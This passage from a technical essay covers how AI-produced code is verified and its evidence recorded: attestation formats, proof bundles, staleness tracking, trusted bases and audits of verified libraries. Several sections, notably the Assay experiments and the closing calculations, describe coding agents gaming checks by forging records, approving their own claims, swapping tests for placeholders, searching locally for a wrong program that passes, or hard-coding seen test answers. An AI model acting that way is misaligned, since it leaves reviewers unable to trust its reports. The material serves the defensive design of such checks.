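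Established formats can hold most of this information. The in-toto framework, for example, defines signed records of the steps that produce a piece of software. Its statement format identifies files by their hashes and names the type of record, which determines the contents. A company could define a new type for verification claims, with the program as the identified file and the remaining lines of the manifest as the contents. Existing tools for signing and storing such statements would work without changes.

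The record of the company's decision is closer to a SLSA verification summary, the signed PASSED or FAILED result described earlier. The company would have to require the verifier's version and the policy's hash, and add a field for assumptions. Without that field, another team that received only the summary could not tell that the function needs a nonempty list.

RFC 9334, the architecture for remote attestation, separates the same jobs. An attester's evidence goes to a verifier, whose conclusion reaches the relying party by one of two routes. In the "passport" model, the attester collects the verifier's conclusion and presents it to the relying party, as an agent would if it put a laboratory's signed verdict into its bundle. In the "background-check" model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. The passport model saves the relying party work, but it lets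 the attester look for a lenient verifier, so the relying party needs a list of the verifiers it accepts.

In remote attestation, a computer's report on its own state is only as trustworthy as its signing key is secure. The validity of a formal proof doesn't depend on who sends it, so a company that re-runs the proof-checking kernel hardly needs the producer's signature for the proof itself. That company is both the verifier and the relying party.

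### Three existing layouts

Metere's bundle for an agent skill adds four files to the skill's instructions and scripts:

- `static.json` lists everything each script could do, with the name and version of the analysis tool and a hash of its rules.
- `types.proof` records that the type-checker accepted the function through which the model's requests pass.
- `smt.unsat` contains the question put to the solver and, where the solver can produce one, a certificate that no session up to the bound breaks the rules.
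- `manifest.attest.json` is a signed statement with the hashes of the other three, the identities of the tools and the claimed rating, FORMAL.

If the recipient's own analysis of a script differs from the shipped one, the script, the tool or the tool's rules have changed since the producer's run. To get the top rating, a skill needs both a reproducible analysis and a signature from someone authorized to vouch for that rating.

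Metere's released code has no solver, so it records a hash of the declared capabilities and the bound instead of a certificate. The hash identifies the problem but doesn't help the recipient check the result, so they have to repeat the whole search. The four files also have no place to record assumptions, although the scheme assumes at least that the runtime intercepts every request from the model.

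*SWE-Proof* has a harder problem, because the code that runs is not the code that the verifier checked. For each bug, the benchmark has a patch to the Python repository and a small model of the fix in a language that one of its verifiers can read. One bug made a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The fix has to find the smallest rectangle that contains every point, which means finding the minimum and maximum of each coordinate. The Lean model calls `sampledVertices`, a function that the fix doesn't change, so the proof assumes as an axiom that in one mode this function returns exactly the defining points, in order. If the real function dropped a point, the proof would still be valid, but the histogram might be cut off.

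Most of each bundle connects the model with the repository. The table gives the median length of each part for Nagini, a verifier for annotated Python.

| Part | Lines | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Specification module | 151 | The specification and the verified model of the fix |
| Model of the old code | 153 | Must fail to verify |
| Correspondence map | 102 | Matches the model to the Python patch, one operation at a time |
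| Provenance map | 95 | Names what each symbol and axiom stands for in the repository |
| Axiom probes | 175 | Run the real functions to look for violations of the axioms |
| Comparison tests | 300 | Run the model and the patched code on the same inputs |
| Labeled programs | 529 | Right and wrong programs, with the verdict each must get |
| Admission record | 733 | Every check and its outcome, and attacks that failed |

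Each step in the correspondence map must copy an operation into the model exactly, replace a type with one that the verifier can express, or replace a call to unchanged code with an axiom. Any other step counts as a defect. The provenance map shows, for example, which attribute of a Python object an integer in the model represents.

The comparison tests ran 129.8 million inputs for the 500 main tasks without finding a disagreement. This is good evidence for the Nagini models, because removing their annotations leaves ordinary Python that the tests can run. The models for the other two verifiers don't run as they are, so an agent translated them into Python, and the tests compared the translations with the repository. An error in a translation could hide an error in the model, and *SWE-Proof* calls these translations the weakest link in its guarantee.

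A bundle can pass even when its model misrepresents the code. Bundles for two of the verifiers passed on one such task, which came from a second collection with larger fixes. The old and new code turned out to compute the same values, and the hidden test detected only a difference in how one function called another. The models of the old code failed to verify, as the admission rule required, but only because they computed a value that the real code never produces. The benchmark's builders withdrew both bundles.

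If a check doesn't apply to a bundle, the admission record lists it as "inapplicable" rather than as a pass. For example, the probes have nothing to test in a bundle without axioms. This prevents one kind of vacuous pass, since a reader can see which checks never ran.

A relying party could feasibly repeat much of this. Running all the labeled programs for the 500 tasks took about 72 hours of computing, or roughly three minutes per bundle. The main proof takes 6 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the verifier. Reading the two maps takes a person much longer, and no tool can confirm that the maps are right.

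He and Yu propose the most general layout, though they have not tested it. Their validation function takes a program and a specification and returns either an evidence object or ⊥, a symbol for rejection:

Validate(*I*, *P*) ∈ 𝓔 ∪ {⊥}

Here 𝓔 is the set of valid evidence objects. A failed check produces no evidence for acceptance, so a downstream system can't treat a log of failures as a pass. An "Evidence Chain" links the specification, the program, the validators' runs and the final decision.

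One example is a service that scores payments for fraud. One folder holds the interface, the required behavior, the permitted resources, the list of required validators and the evidence. The admission record contains hashes of the specification and the program, the result and version of each of three validators, the decision and a signature. One validator tried 5,000 generated cases and found no counterexample. Another measured a response time of 61 milliseconds, under the limit of 75.

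Unlike the list function's manifest, the record doesn't include the validators' hashes, their commands or any assumptions. He and Yu's theorem also doesn't apply to the example, because it requires a sound validator. One required behavior is that, for every request, a larger payment never lowers the risk score. A tool that tries 5,000 cases can miss a violation, so it isn't sound. The record is still useful, but it shows only that the 5,000 cases passed.

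### When evidence goes out of date

The manifest describes files as they were on 3 December. Later changes affect the claim in different ways.

| Change | Effect on the claim | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the function | The claim is about a different file | Gets a new proof if the old one fails |
| A library that the function uses changes | The function may behave differently | Builds and checks it again |
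| The company changes the requirement | The claim is true, but about the old requirement | Requests a new proof |
| The company upgrades its compiler | The proof is still valid, but the assumption now concerns another compiler | Reviews the assumption |
| A new version of the kernel comes out | None | Nothing, unless the release fixes a defect |
| The registry withdraws the kernel's entry | Unconfirmed | Runs a corrected version |

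Changes to libraries and other dependencies are the easiest to miss, because the function's own file and hash stay the same. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) presents a tool that detects these changes. The tool records claims by coding agents, such as "the tests pass", and determines which are out of date after each change.

It divides a repository into modules, which are folders of code. The *dependency cone* of a module consists of the module and everything it imports, directly or through other modules. Let *h*(*m*) be the hash of module *m*'s own files, and let *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ be the modules it imports directly. Leaving aside modules that import each other, which share one hash, the cone hash is

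*ĥ*(*m*) = *H*(*h*(*m*), *ĥ*(*d*₁), …, *ĥ*(*d*ₖ))

A claim about *m* includes the value of *ĥ*(*m*) at the time of the check. The claim is fresh as long as the current value is the same.

Suppose a module `report` imports `listmax`, and `listmax` imports `compare`. An edit to `compare` changes its hash. The cone hash of `listmax` includes that hash, so it changes too, and so does the cone hash of `report`. Claims about all three modules become outdated. An edit to `report` affects only claims about `report`. A claim becomes outdated exactly when something in its cone changes, provided that Assay tracks every import and no two different inputs have the same hash.

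Tiwari and colleagues compared cone hashes with two simpler methods on five open-source projects. Hashing the whole repository makes every claim outdated after any edit. Hashing only the module misses changes in whatever it imports. The table shows averages over 100 random choices of four edited modules.

| Project | Modules | Claims to re-check with cone hashes | Outdated claims missed with the module's own hash |
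|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |

The last column is a strong argument against hashing a module by itself. The savings are less certain, because developers don't edit modules at random. FastAPI's figure of 7.9% is low because it has many example modules, which nothing else imports. Its main package had 38 commits in 90 days, and an edit there affects 177 of the 195 modules, or 91%. For the changes its developers actually make, the share of claims to re-check is probably well above 7.9%.

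The experiment also can't show whether cone hashes miss anything, because it assumes Assay's own map of imports is correct. For most languages, Assay finds imports by searching for text patterns, so it misses modules that a program loads while it runs. A claim that depends on such a module would stay fresh after the module changed. Tiwari and colleagues call this the largest source of unsoundness and recommend getting the imports from each language's build tools.

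Before a merge, Assay also checks *coverage*, which is whether there is evidence for every module the change requires. The smallest changes need passing tests for the edited modules. Larger ones need passing tests for every module whose cone contains an edit, and the riskiest also need a scan for leaked passwords and a person's approval. An agent that edits `compare` and tests only `compare` would usually fail this check, because the edit might have broken `listmax` and `report`.

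Tiwari and colleagues tried 12 scripted scenarios on a small Python project. The gate let the 3 honest ones through and blocked all 9 dishonest ones, which included outdated evidence, forged records and an agent approving its own claim. In one scenario, the agent broke the code and replaced the test that would have caught it with a placeholder. The remaining tests passed, and a careless reviewer approved the change. The gate still blocked it because fewer tests had run than before and nobody had signed off on the reduction.

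The same people designed the attacks and the defenses, so a score of 9 out of 9 shows that the defenses work as intended, not that they are hard to get around. The test count is an obvious weakness, because an agent could replace each deleted test with a trivial one and keep the number the same. Tiwari and colleagues propose tracking individual tests, which would expose this. They also point out that an agent that can read the signing key can forge any record, and that the gate checks whether evidence is plausible but not whether it is sufficient.

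Assay's hashes cover files in the repository, so every claim stays fresh even after someone upgrades a compiler or a test runner. The list function's manifest therefore includes the library and the verifier. Proofs can need fewer re-checks than tests, because Dafny and Verus check a function against the specifications of the functions it calls, not their code. If somebody rewrites `compare` and proves that it still meets its old specification, the proof for `listmax` remains valid, so a company could record the hash of that specification instead of the hash of the code.

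Sometimes no file changes at all, but the program's surroundings do. In He and Yu's fraud example, a shift in traffic makes the service request data twice for some payments, although its specification allows one request. A separate monitor notices this and adds a signed entry to a ledger. Each entry includes a hash of the one before:

*E*ₜ = *H*(*E*ₜ₋₁, *P*, *I*ᵥ, *R*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *t*)

*I*ᵥ is the deployed version of the program, *R*ₜ contains the observations from the latest interval, and *A*ₜ is the monitor's verdict. Nobody can change an old entry without invalidating the later ones, unless they have the key and rewrite those too. If the monitor reports a violation, an agent can use it to write a repair, which has to go through the full validation again. The monitor detects only what it measures, and only after it has happened. For the list function, it could report that somebody had passed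 an empty list, but preventing that would require a check before the call.

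## Accounting for what is still taken on trust

Even if every step of the company's procedure succeeds and the list function goes into use, the function can still return a wrong number because of a fault that none of the steps examined. The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted claim to be true. The manifest lists three of these assumptions, but there are more.

The table shows the layers for the list function. The second row covers the case where the agent wrote the function in Rust, because a function written in Lean needs no translation.

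| Layer | Possible error | How it would show | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | It allows a result that is not in the list | A user gets a wrong answer from a program that passed | Examples of right and wrong answers; approval by someone other than the producer |
| Translation from code to logic | Rust's signed numbers become natural numbers in Lean, so the version that starts at 0 passes | The Rust function and its Lean version disagree on some input | Running both on the same inputs; a proof about the compiled code |
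| Solver or kernel | It accepts an invalid step | A second checker disagrees, or somebody proves "False" | A small kernel; independent checkers; certificates |
| Added axioms | An axiom states that the function is correct | It appears in a list of the proof's axioms | Refusing every axiom that is not on a short approved list |
| Compiler | It reverses a comparison | The result changes with the compiler or its settings | A compiler with its own proof; a proof about the compiled code |
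| Machine model | It misdescribes the processor's comparison instruction | A real processor and the model give different results | Running many instructions on both |
| Hardware | A faulty chip changes a bit | The same file gives different results on two machines | Error-correcting memory; a proof about the processor's design |
| Registry operator | A defective kernel stays on the approved list | A public notice names a version that the registry still approves | A second source of notices; a public log of changes |
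| Signing key | A thief signs a false "accepted" | The key's owner has no record of the signature | Running the check again; keys that expire |

Re-running the kernel will not expose a bad specification, because a sound kernel will always accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### AlphaProof Code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of `libsignal`, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 trusted lines, which contain the specifications and a semantics of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors. The semantics defines exactly what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory.

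Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, welcomed the project, and a reader asked in the comments who was going to read six million lines. At five seconds per line, the speed assumed earlier for code review, reading them all would take about 9,000 hours, or more than four working years. The trusted lines would take 36 hours at the same speed. A specification has to be read much more slowly, but a small team could still read all the trusted lines.

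The page summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million" lines instead of 6.5 million. The difference hardly matters to a relying party, because mistakes in the generated lines can't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem.

People worked with AI models to write the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Prover agents then searched for proofs on their own. A gatekeeping step accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so an agent cannot succeed by proving an easier theorem. This step cannot check whether the approved specification expresses what Signal's users need, which is why the human review matters so much.

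The agents also audited the finished proof and marked about 1% of it for human review. If that is 1% of the 6.5 million lines, it comes to 65,000 lines, which is more than the whole trusted part. A simple tool can list every definition that a theorem's statement uses, so a relying party doesn't have to depend on the agents' choice of what to review. Those definitions need review because an error in one can change what the theorem means, whereas an error elsewhere in the proof can only make the kernel reject it.

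### Which code the Signal proofs cover

The proofs cover the handshake in which two people's devices agree on a first secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The properties include *forward secrecy*, which protects old messages if a key leaks later, and *post-compromise security*, which restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device.

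VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the team compiled version 0.105.4 of `libsignal` and a companion library called `spqr` for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors, then proved ten theorems about the resulting file. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this file is a harness, a small program built around the library's functions for one-to-one sessions and messages, rather than all of `libsignal`. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, puts the analyzed code at 560 kilobytes.

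Because the theorems are about the compiled file, nobody has to trust the Rust compiler that produced it. If the compiler had broken one of the properties, no valid proof of that property would exist. But this applies only to that file, and the Signal app on a phone is a different file with a different hash. DeepMind expects the results to carry over only if the app runs the protocol code unchanged. The phone's owner still has to trust the compiler, the rest of the app and the operating system.

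The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. They don't cover group chats, use across several devices, key generation or *side channels*, which leak secrets through effects such as timing or power use. If an app generated keys that an attacker could guess, the attacker could read the messages even though all ten theorems would still be true.

According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the team also tested the system on two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. The team restored them in a separate copy of the code, and each time the agents proved that the faulty code was insecure. This is better evidence than a failed search for a proof, but two bugs that the team chose itself are a small sample.

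### From source code to the processor

Most projects instead prove properties of source code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) does this for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The Aeneas tool translates the Rust code into Lean, where the proofs show that each function computes what the published standard requires and never stops with an error. The trusted base includes the Rust compiler, the specifications, and every program that calls the library, since callers have to respect the preconditions.

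The conditions attached to SymCrypt's internal helper functions don't have to be taken on trust. One proof shows that the helper meets its condition, and another uses that condition in a proof about the main function. If the condition is wrong, one of the two proofs fails. A condition has to be taken on trust only if one of these proofs is missing, as happens at the edge of the verified code.

The translation tool, Aeneas, is still taken on trust. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which coordinates proofs about another Rust library, curve25519-dalek, includes both Aeneas and Lean's proof checker in a published list headed "What You Need to Trust". The list is a good idea, but its claim that Lean's kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" is too strong, given the kernel defects of July and August 2026.

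*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, a tool that translates Rust into F* in 35 phases, and identifies three kinds of gap between the Rust source and the code that the proofs are about. In one, the translation distorts security-relevant parts of the program. Someone who reads only the F* version won't see this, because the translated program is consistent with its proof.

A proof about machine code removes the need to trust the translator and the compiler. *SafeJIT* (2026) gives such a proof for a JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs. Its trusted base excludes the C compiler, assembler, linker and standard C library. It instead includes a model of the RISC-V instruction set, a model of how the operating system loads and serves a program, and a check that the bytes in the proof match those of the executable.

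SafeJIT deliberately uses a pessimistic model of the operating system, in which almost any request may fail with any error code. After the engine writes new instructions, it has to clear the old ones from the processor's cache, and in the model this may also fail, leaving the old ones in place. This is a sensible way to lower the risk of relying on a model, because including failures that never occur makes the proof harder but still valid, while omitting one that does occur means the proof doesn't cover the real machine.

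The alternative is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program does only what the source program allows, provided the source program cannot go wrong. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported it to Lean in six weeks. The preprocessor, which prepares the C text, and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, still have no proof. CompCert4Lean must itself be compiled, so its trusted base includes the Lean compiler, an ordinary C compiler and Lean's runtime system.

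Proofs can extend down to the processor's design. *Granite* (2026) starts from a contract of about 700 lines that states what a group of RISC-V instructions does and what its timing may reveal, and proves that a processor design satisfies it. If a proof about software uses the same contract, the contract no longer has to be trusted, for the same reason that SymCrypt's helper conditions don't. The parts still taken on trust are a model of the memory system, a model of the outside world, the kernel of the Rocq (formerly Coq) proof assistant, and the tool that prints the design in the form chip designers use. No proof covers a manufacturing fault in a particular chip.

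### A small kernel or a large solver

De Moura argues that a Lean proof can come from anywhere, including an AI system, because a small kernel checks every step. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, lists independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean. Independent kernels are practical only because a kernel is small enough for one person or a small team to rewrite.

Dafny translates the program into Boogie, a simpler language, and the Boogie verifier turns the result into a logical formula, which it sends to a solver. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (Parthasarathy, Dardinier et al., 2024) reports that Dafny's translation to Boogie has 17,200 lines of code. The Boogie verifier has more than 30,000 lines, and a solver can have hundreds of thousands. A bug in any of these components could lead Dafny to accept an incorrect program.

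The list function shows how a translation bug could do this. Boogie must prove the conditions in `assert` commands and takes those in `assume` commands as given. To handle the loop, Boogie proves that the running best is correct when the loop starts, then assumes that it is correct before an arbitrary step and proves that it is still correct afterward. Suppose a bug made Boogie skip the proof for the start of the loop. The faulty function, which starts at 0, would pass because each of its steps is correct if the running best was correct before that step.

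Nobody has proved the whole Boogie verifier correct, and Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers (2021), in *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator*, consider this impractical for a large C# program that has gone through more than 5,000 changes. Their version of Boogie instead produces a certificate for every run, which the proof assistant Isabelle checks. Let *P*₀ be the program that enters the main phases, *P*₁ the version without loops, *P*₂ the version in which assumptions have replaced assignments, and *F* the final formula. The certificate proves

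valid(*F*) ⇒ correct(*P*₂) ⇒ correct(*P*₁) ⇒ correct(*P*₀)

In the example with the missing proof, *P*₁ would be correct and *P*₀ would not, so the last step would be false and Isabelle would reject any certificate for it. Bugs in Boogie are therefore harmless if they either don't affect the run in question or make the certificate fail.

The certificate doesn't show that *F* is valid. The solver checks that, and its result needs a separate certificate. The 2021 version also leaves out a few small steps before *P*₀ and some features of the language, including maps and fixed-width machine numbers. "Correct" here means only that the program never reaches a false assertion, so a program that loops forever without reaching one counts as correct, and showing that a program stops requires a separate proof.

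The 2024 work extends the chain upward to Viper, the intermediate language that Nagini and several other verifiers use. Isabelle automatically checked the certificates for all the test programs. The supported part of Viper does not include loops, which Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues say would be straightforward to add. The method also does not yet cover Dafny's translation, so a relying party who uses Dafny for the list function still depends on all 17,200 lines.

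The comparison favors the small kernel, but by less than the line counts suggest. If the program is in Rust, Lean also needs a translator, and the kernel cannot detect the translator's mistakes. Because the kernel checks the proof, users don't have to trust the solver or whatever searched for the proof, but they still have to trust the steps that produce the theorem.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

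A person or agent who can't finish a proof in Lean can write `sorry`. Lean then accepts the statement for now and records that it depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a missing proof is easy to find if somebody asks for the list.

*PerMIT* (2026), which protects the stored memory of AI agents from tampering, lists the axioms its main theorems depend on. The list contains two of Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorryAx`. PerMIT also identifies parts of its argument that exist only on paper, including the probability bounds and the protocol that lets several users share information. These parts can't appear in an axiom list because they aren't written in Lean.

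In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu ran this kind of check on 635 published AI-generated proofs of benchmark mathematics problems, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`. When only the standard axioms were allowed, all of DeepSeek's proofs passed and 11 of Kimina's failed.

The 11 proofs all use `native_decide`. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) explains that this command settles a finite question by running compiled code, while the ordinary `decide` has the kernel work through the computation. `native_decide` is much more convenient for big computations, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. A company whose registry entry allows only the three standard axioms would therefore refuse the 11 proofs, even though the theorems may well be true. It would also have to refuse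 SafeJIT's proof, which relies on a compiled checker for some steps. In each case, the company would need either a written exception or a slower proof.

A third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, had no proofs to audit for one benchmark. Its "released proofs" were the original problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Yang and colleagues note that the accompanying paper doesn't state this explicitly. Running Lean on the files would have produced a warning, so it seems few people had done so.

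VeriLib, a website and set of tools from the Beneficial AI Foundation, lets readers see these gaps without running anything. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, presents it as an answer to the bare label "verified". It shows every `sorry`, every axiom and every `admit` (a similar placeholder in other tools), with a classified reason for each. Separate programs extract this information from Rust, Verus and Lean projects and merge it into one graph of which functions call which, so a user can see when a function with a complete proof calls one whose proof is missing.

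This is the most useful display of the trusted base among these projects, but VeriLib can find only gaps that somebody marked in the code. A specification with a wrong constant looks the same as a correct one, and a reason such as "standard cryptographic assumption" is still somebody's judgment.

### Defects in verified libraries

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper). Their developers had proved only part of the code. The paper reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in code without proofs and four in the specifications and proofs themselves.

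One of the nine made some Signal messages fail to decrypt, because versions of the code for different processors used different orders for the bytes of a number. A proof about one version would not have revealed this. In another case, a counter could run past its maximum and start again at zero. The library would then reuse a *nonce*, a number that an encryption method must never use twice with the same key.

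Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* explains the other four. They belong to three different layers of the trusted base:

- One specification had a wrong constant, left over from copying and pasting.
- Another specification omitted a step of the encryption.
- A proof claimed that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4,095, stay within the range of a single bit. This got through only because the build accepted that file without fully checking it.
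- An axiom described a processor's multiplication instruction as multiplying a number by itself. For 3 and 5, it gives 9 instead of 15.

A careful reader could have found the first two by comparing the specification with the published standard. Running the verifier would have revealed the third. The fourth is the most dangerous kind, because a false axiom can support any number of valid-looking proofs.

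Kobeissi's audit needs only a text editor and a command line. The auditor searches for annotations and build settings that exclude code from checking, compares the specifications with the standards, confirms that the proof obligations reach the solver, and compares the advertising with the results. Kobeissi found the same types of gap in Amazon's verified cryptographic code. But Amazon states which parts its proofs cover, runs the proofs after every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified on which platform.

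Cryspen's co-founder, Bhargavan, replied a week after the first version of the paper appeared. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), he writes that he has learned to be precise about what formally verified code guarantees, and that the company has begun to revise its documentation. The two sides seem to agree on the remedy. Kobeissi's thirteen cases show that "formally verified" on a website is too vague to be the claim in a manifest. Because they come mainly from one company's code, they don't show that verified libraries are worse than others, or how common such defects are.

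The dispute also involved the people who run RustSec, a public list of security notices about Rust packages that many companies rely on. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a RustSec maintainer blocked Kobeissi and closed his proposed notices, but later published them. This is one hostile commentator's account, but whoever was right, everybody who depends on the list goes on using the defective version while a notice is missing.

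The operator of a verifier registry has the same power. A company can reduce the risk by following a second source of notices and asking the operator to publish every change and every rejected report. The registry's signing key needs more protection than a producer's, because a thief who has it can approve a kernel that accepts everything. If a thief uses a producer's key to send a false bundle, the company will catch it by running the kernel.

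### Two illustrative calculations

Both calculations use invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of the programs that agents submit are wrong, that 1% of the wrong ones pass anyway, and that 90% of the right ones pass. The other right ones fail because of weak proofs or time limits. Out of 10,000 programs, 1,000 are wrong and 10 of those pass, while 9,000 are right and 8,100 of those pass. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is

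10 / (10 + 8,100) ≈ 0.12%

That is about one in 800, compared with one in ten before the check. The 0.12% depends heavily on who submits the programs. If 90% of them were wrong, the same verifier, with the same error rates, would pass 90 wrong programs and 900 right ones, so about 9% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

So far, each program gets one attempt. Now suppose that a producer has only wrong programs but may submit 100 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

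1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Limiting the number of submissions doesn't help much, because the agent usually has its own copy of the verifier. It can test a thousand candidates locally and submit only the one that passes. If the producers of all 1,000 wrong programs in the first example made 100 attempts each, about 634 would get a wrong program accepted. Even if all 9,000 right programs also passed, 6.6% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

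Independence can fail in either direction. A verifier usually gives the same program the same verdict each time, so submitting one wrong program 100 times is no more likely to get it accepted than submitting it once. A hundred slight variations will probably all be rejected for the same reason. In both cases, the chance of a wrong program being accepted stays close to 1%.

But an agent that reads the verifier's error messages can improve with each attempt, and its chance may be well above 63%. It needs only one attempt if it knows of a defect in the kernel or if the specification is too weak. Against a producer that searches deliberately, the company therefore needs to know whether any wrong program can pass and how hard it would be to find one, rather than the 1%.

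### Does every verifier need another verifier?

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. If the company needs a verifier to trust the list function, it seems to need a second verifier to trust the first, and a third to trust the second. This objection has three usual replies.

One way to limit what must be taken on trust is to end the chain with a checker small enough for people to read. Necula and Lee's checker took up five pages. This protects well against errors in the search for a proof, since nobody has to trust the search, but even a short checker can still have bugs. The 5,000-line checker proposed for Linux had 13.

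Another response is to run independent checkers and require them to agree. If two checkers each pass 1% of wrong programs, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of wrong programs pass both. A producer with 100 attempts then has about a 1% chance of getting a wrong program accepted, instead of 63%. A second checker gives no protection against a fault it shares with the first because one copied the faulty part from the other. The kernel defects of summer 2026 showed that such copying happens, and that unrelated kernels can be vulnerable at the same time. Refusal tests can expose some of these faults before anyone exploits them. Agreement between checkers doesn't help if both are given the same wrong theorem.

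The third reply is to prove the checker correct, as Cai and colleagues did for Keel, the replacement for the Linux checker. They first wrote the checker as an ordinary Lean program, which serves as the specification. They then wrote a second version in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean. They proved that this second version accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution, that it never misuses memory, and that its running time and memory use are bounded. A printing tool turns it into the C code that runs in Linux.

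The proof covers the same kind of mistake as the 13 bugs. It does not cover the printing tool, the C compiler, the definitions of C and of machine arithmetic, or the part of Linux that writes the formula. The C compiler and that part of Linux already had to be trusted before Keel, while the printing tool and the definition of C are new. This is a good trade because a printing tool has a much simpler job than a proof checker, and Cai and colleagues compared their definition of C with the one CompCert uses.

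Keel's proof depends on Lean's kernel, so the same objection applies to the kernel, and it can't be answered completely. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A proof that Lean's kernel never accepts "False" therefore has to assume something beyond Lean's own logic.

In practice, the regress is short, because the chains tend to end in the same place. The proofs for Keel, CompCert4Lean, SafeJIT and AlphaProof Code all depend on Lean's kernel. Many people therefore have a reason to look for bugs in one fairly small program, which is probably the best protection available. However, one defect in the kernel could undermine all four.

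For the list function, two up-to-date kernels that share no code are probably enough. A company that installs code in an operating system has good reason to want a checker that has itself been proved correct as well. None of these measures helps with the specification or the machine model, because these define what the proof is about. The company can test the model only against real processors, and the specification only against what people wanted the code to do.

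## Comparing the approach with formal verification and with evaluation

Formal verification produces evidence about a program by proving that it meets a specification, while evaluation does so by running it on chosen cases and scoring the results. A verifier registry and an evidence bundle record that evidence and deliver it to the relying party, who can check it again. They do not produce evidence themselves, so a company can use them with either method. For each property, the company chooses between proof and tests, and then decides whether to keep the result as a bare report or in a form that others can re-check.

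| | Formal verification | Evaluation | Registry and bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The program meets the specification | The program gave acceptable results on these cases | A named verifier accepted this exact program for this exact specification |
| Inputs covered | All that the precondition allows | Those tried, plus an estimate for the rest if the cases are a random sample of real use | Whatever the evidence inside covers |
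| Main assumptions | The specification, the model of the language or machine and the proof checker are right | The cases resemble real use, and the scoring is right | Those of the evidence, plus the registry's upkeep and the security of its keys |
| Cost | Formerly years of expert work, now mostly computing and review of the specification | Running the cases and finding out the right answers | Small for each program, plus the upkeep of the registry |
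| Who can repeat the check | Anyone with the program, the proof and the checker | Anyone with the cases, though publishing them makes them less useful | Anyone who receives the bundle and has the verifier |
| What a producer can exploit | A weak specification, an extra assumption or a bug in the checker | Knowledge of the cases, or a flaw in the scoring | The weakest verifier that the registry still approves |

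### What passing tests show

Suppose that a program gives a wrong result on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in real use. If somebody draws *n* of those inputs independently and at random, the chance that the program handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

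The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the program failed on more than 0.1% of real inputs, 3,000 tests would expose a failure at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the program's failure rate is 0.1% or lower, because that chance also depends on how many bad programs the agent writes.

A failure rate of 0.1% may or may not be acceptable. A service that answers a million requests a day could get 1,000 of them wrong and still be within the bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million tests, each with a known right answer.

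The faulty list function fails only on lists where every number is negative. If one real list in 2,000 is like that, the function passes 3,000 random tests with probability 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22%. The 0.1% bound on the failure rate would be correct, since the true rate is 0.05%, but the function would still be faulty. A verifier with the right specification would reject it every time.

The formula also depends on how the test inputs are chosen. The agent in the original example tested its function only on positive numbers. If it had run 3,000 such tests, the 0.1% bound would apply only to lists of positive numbers.

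The calculation doesn't hold if the producer has seen the tests. The producer could write a program that stores the 3,000 inputs with their answers and returns 0 for everything else. That program always passes, however large *p* is, so the result puts no limit on *p*. An honest agent can do something similar unintentionally by repairing each failure it sees until the only faults left are ones the tests don't reach.

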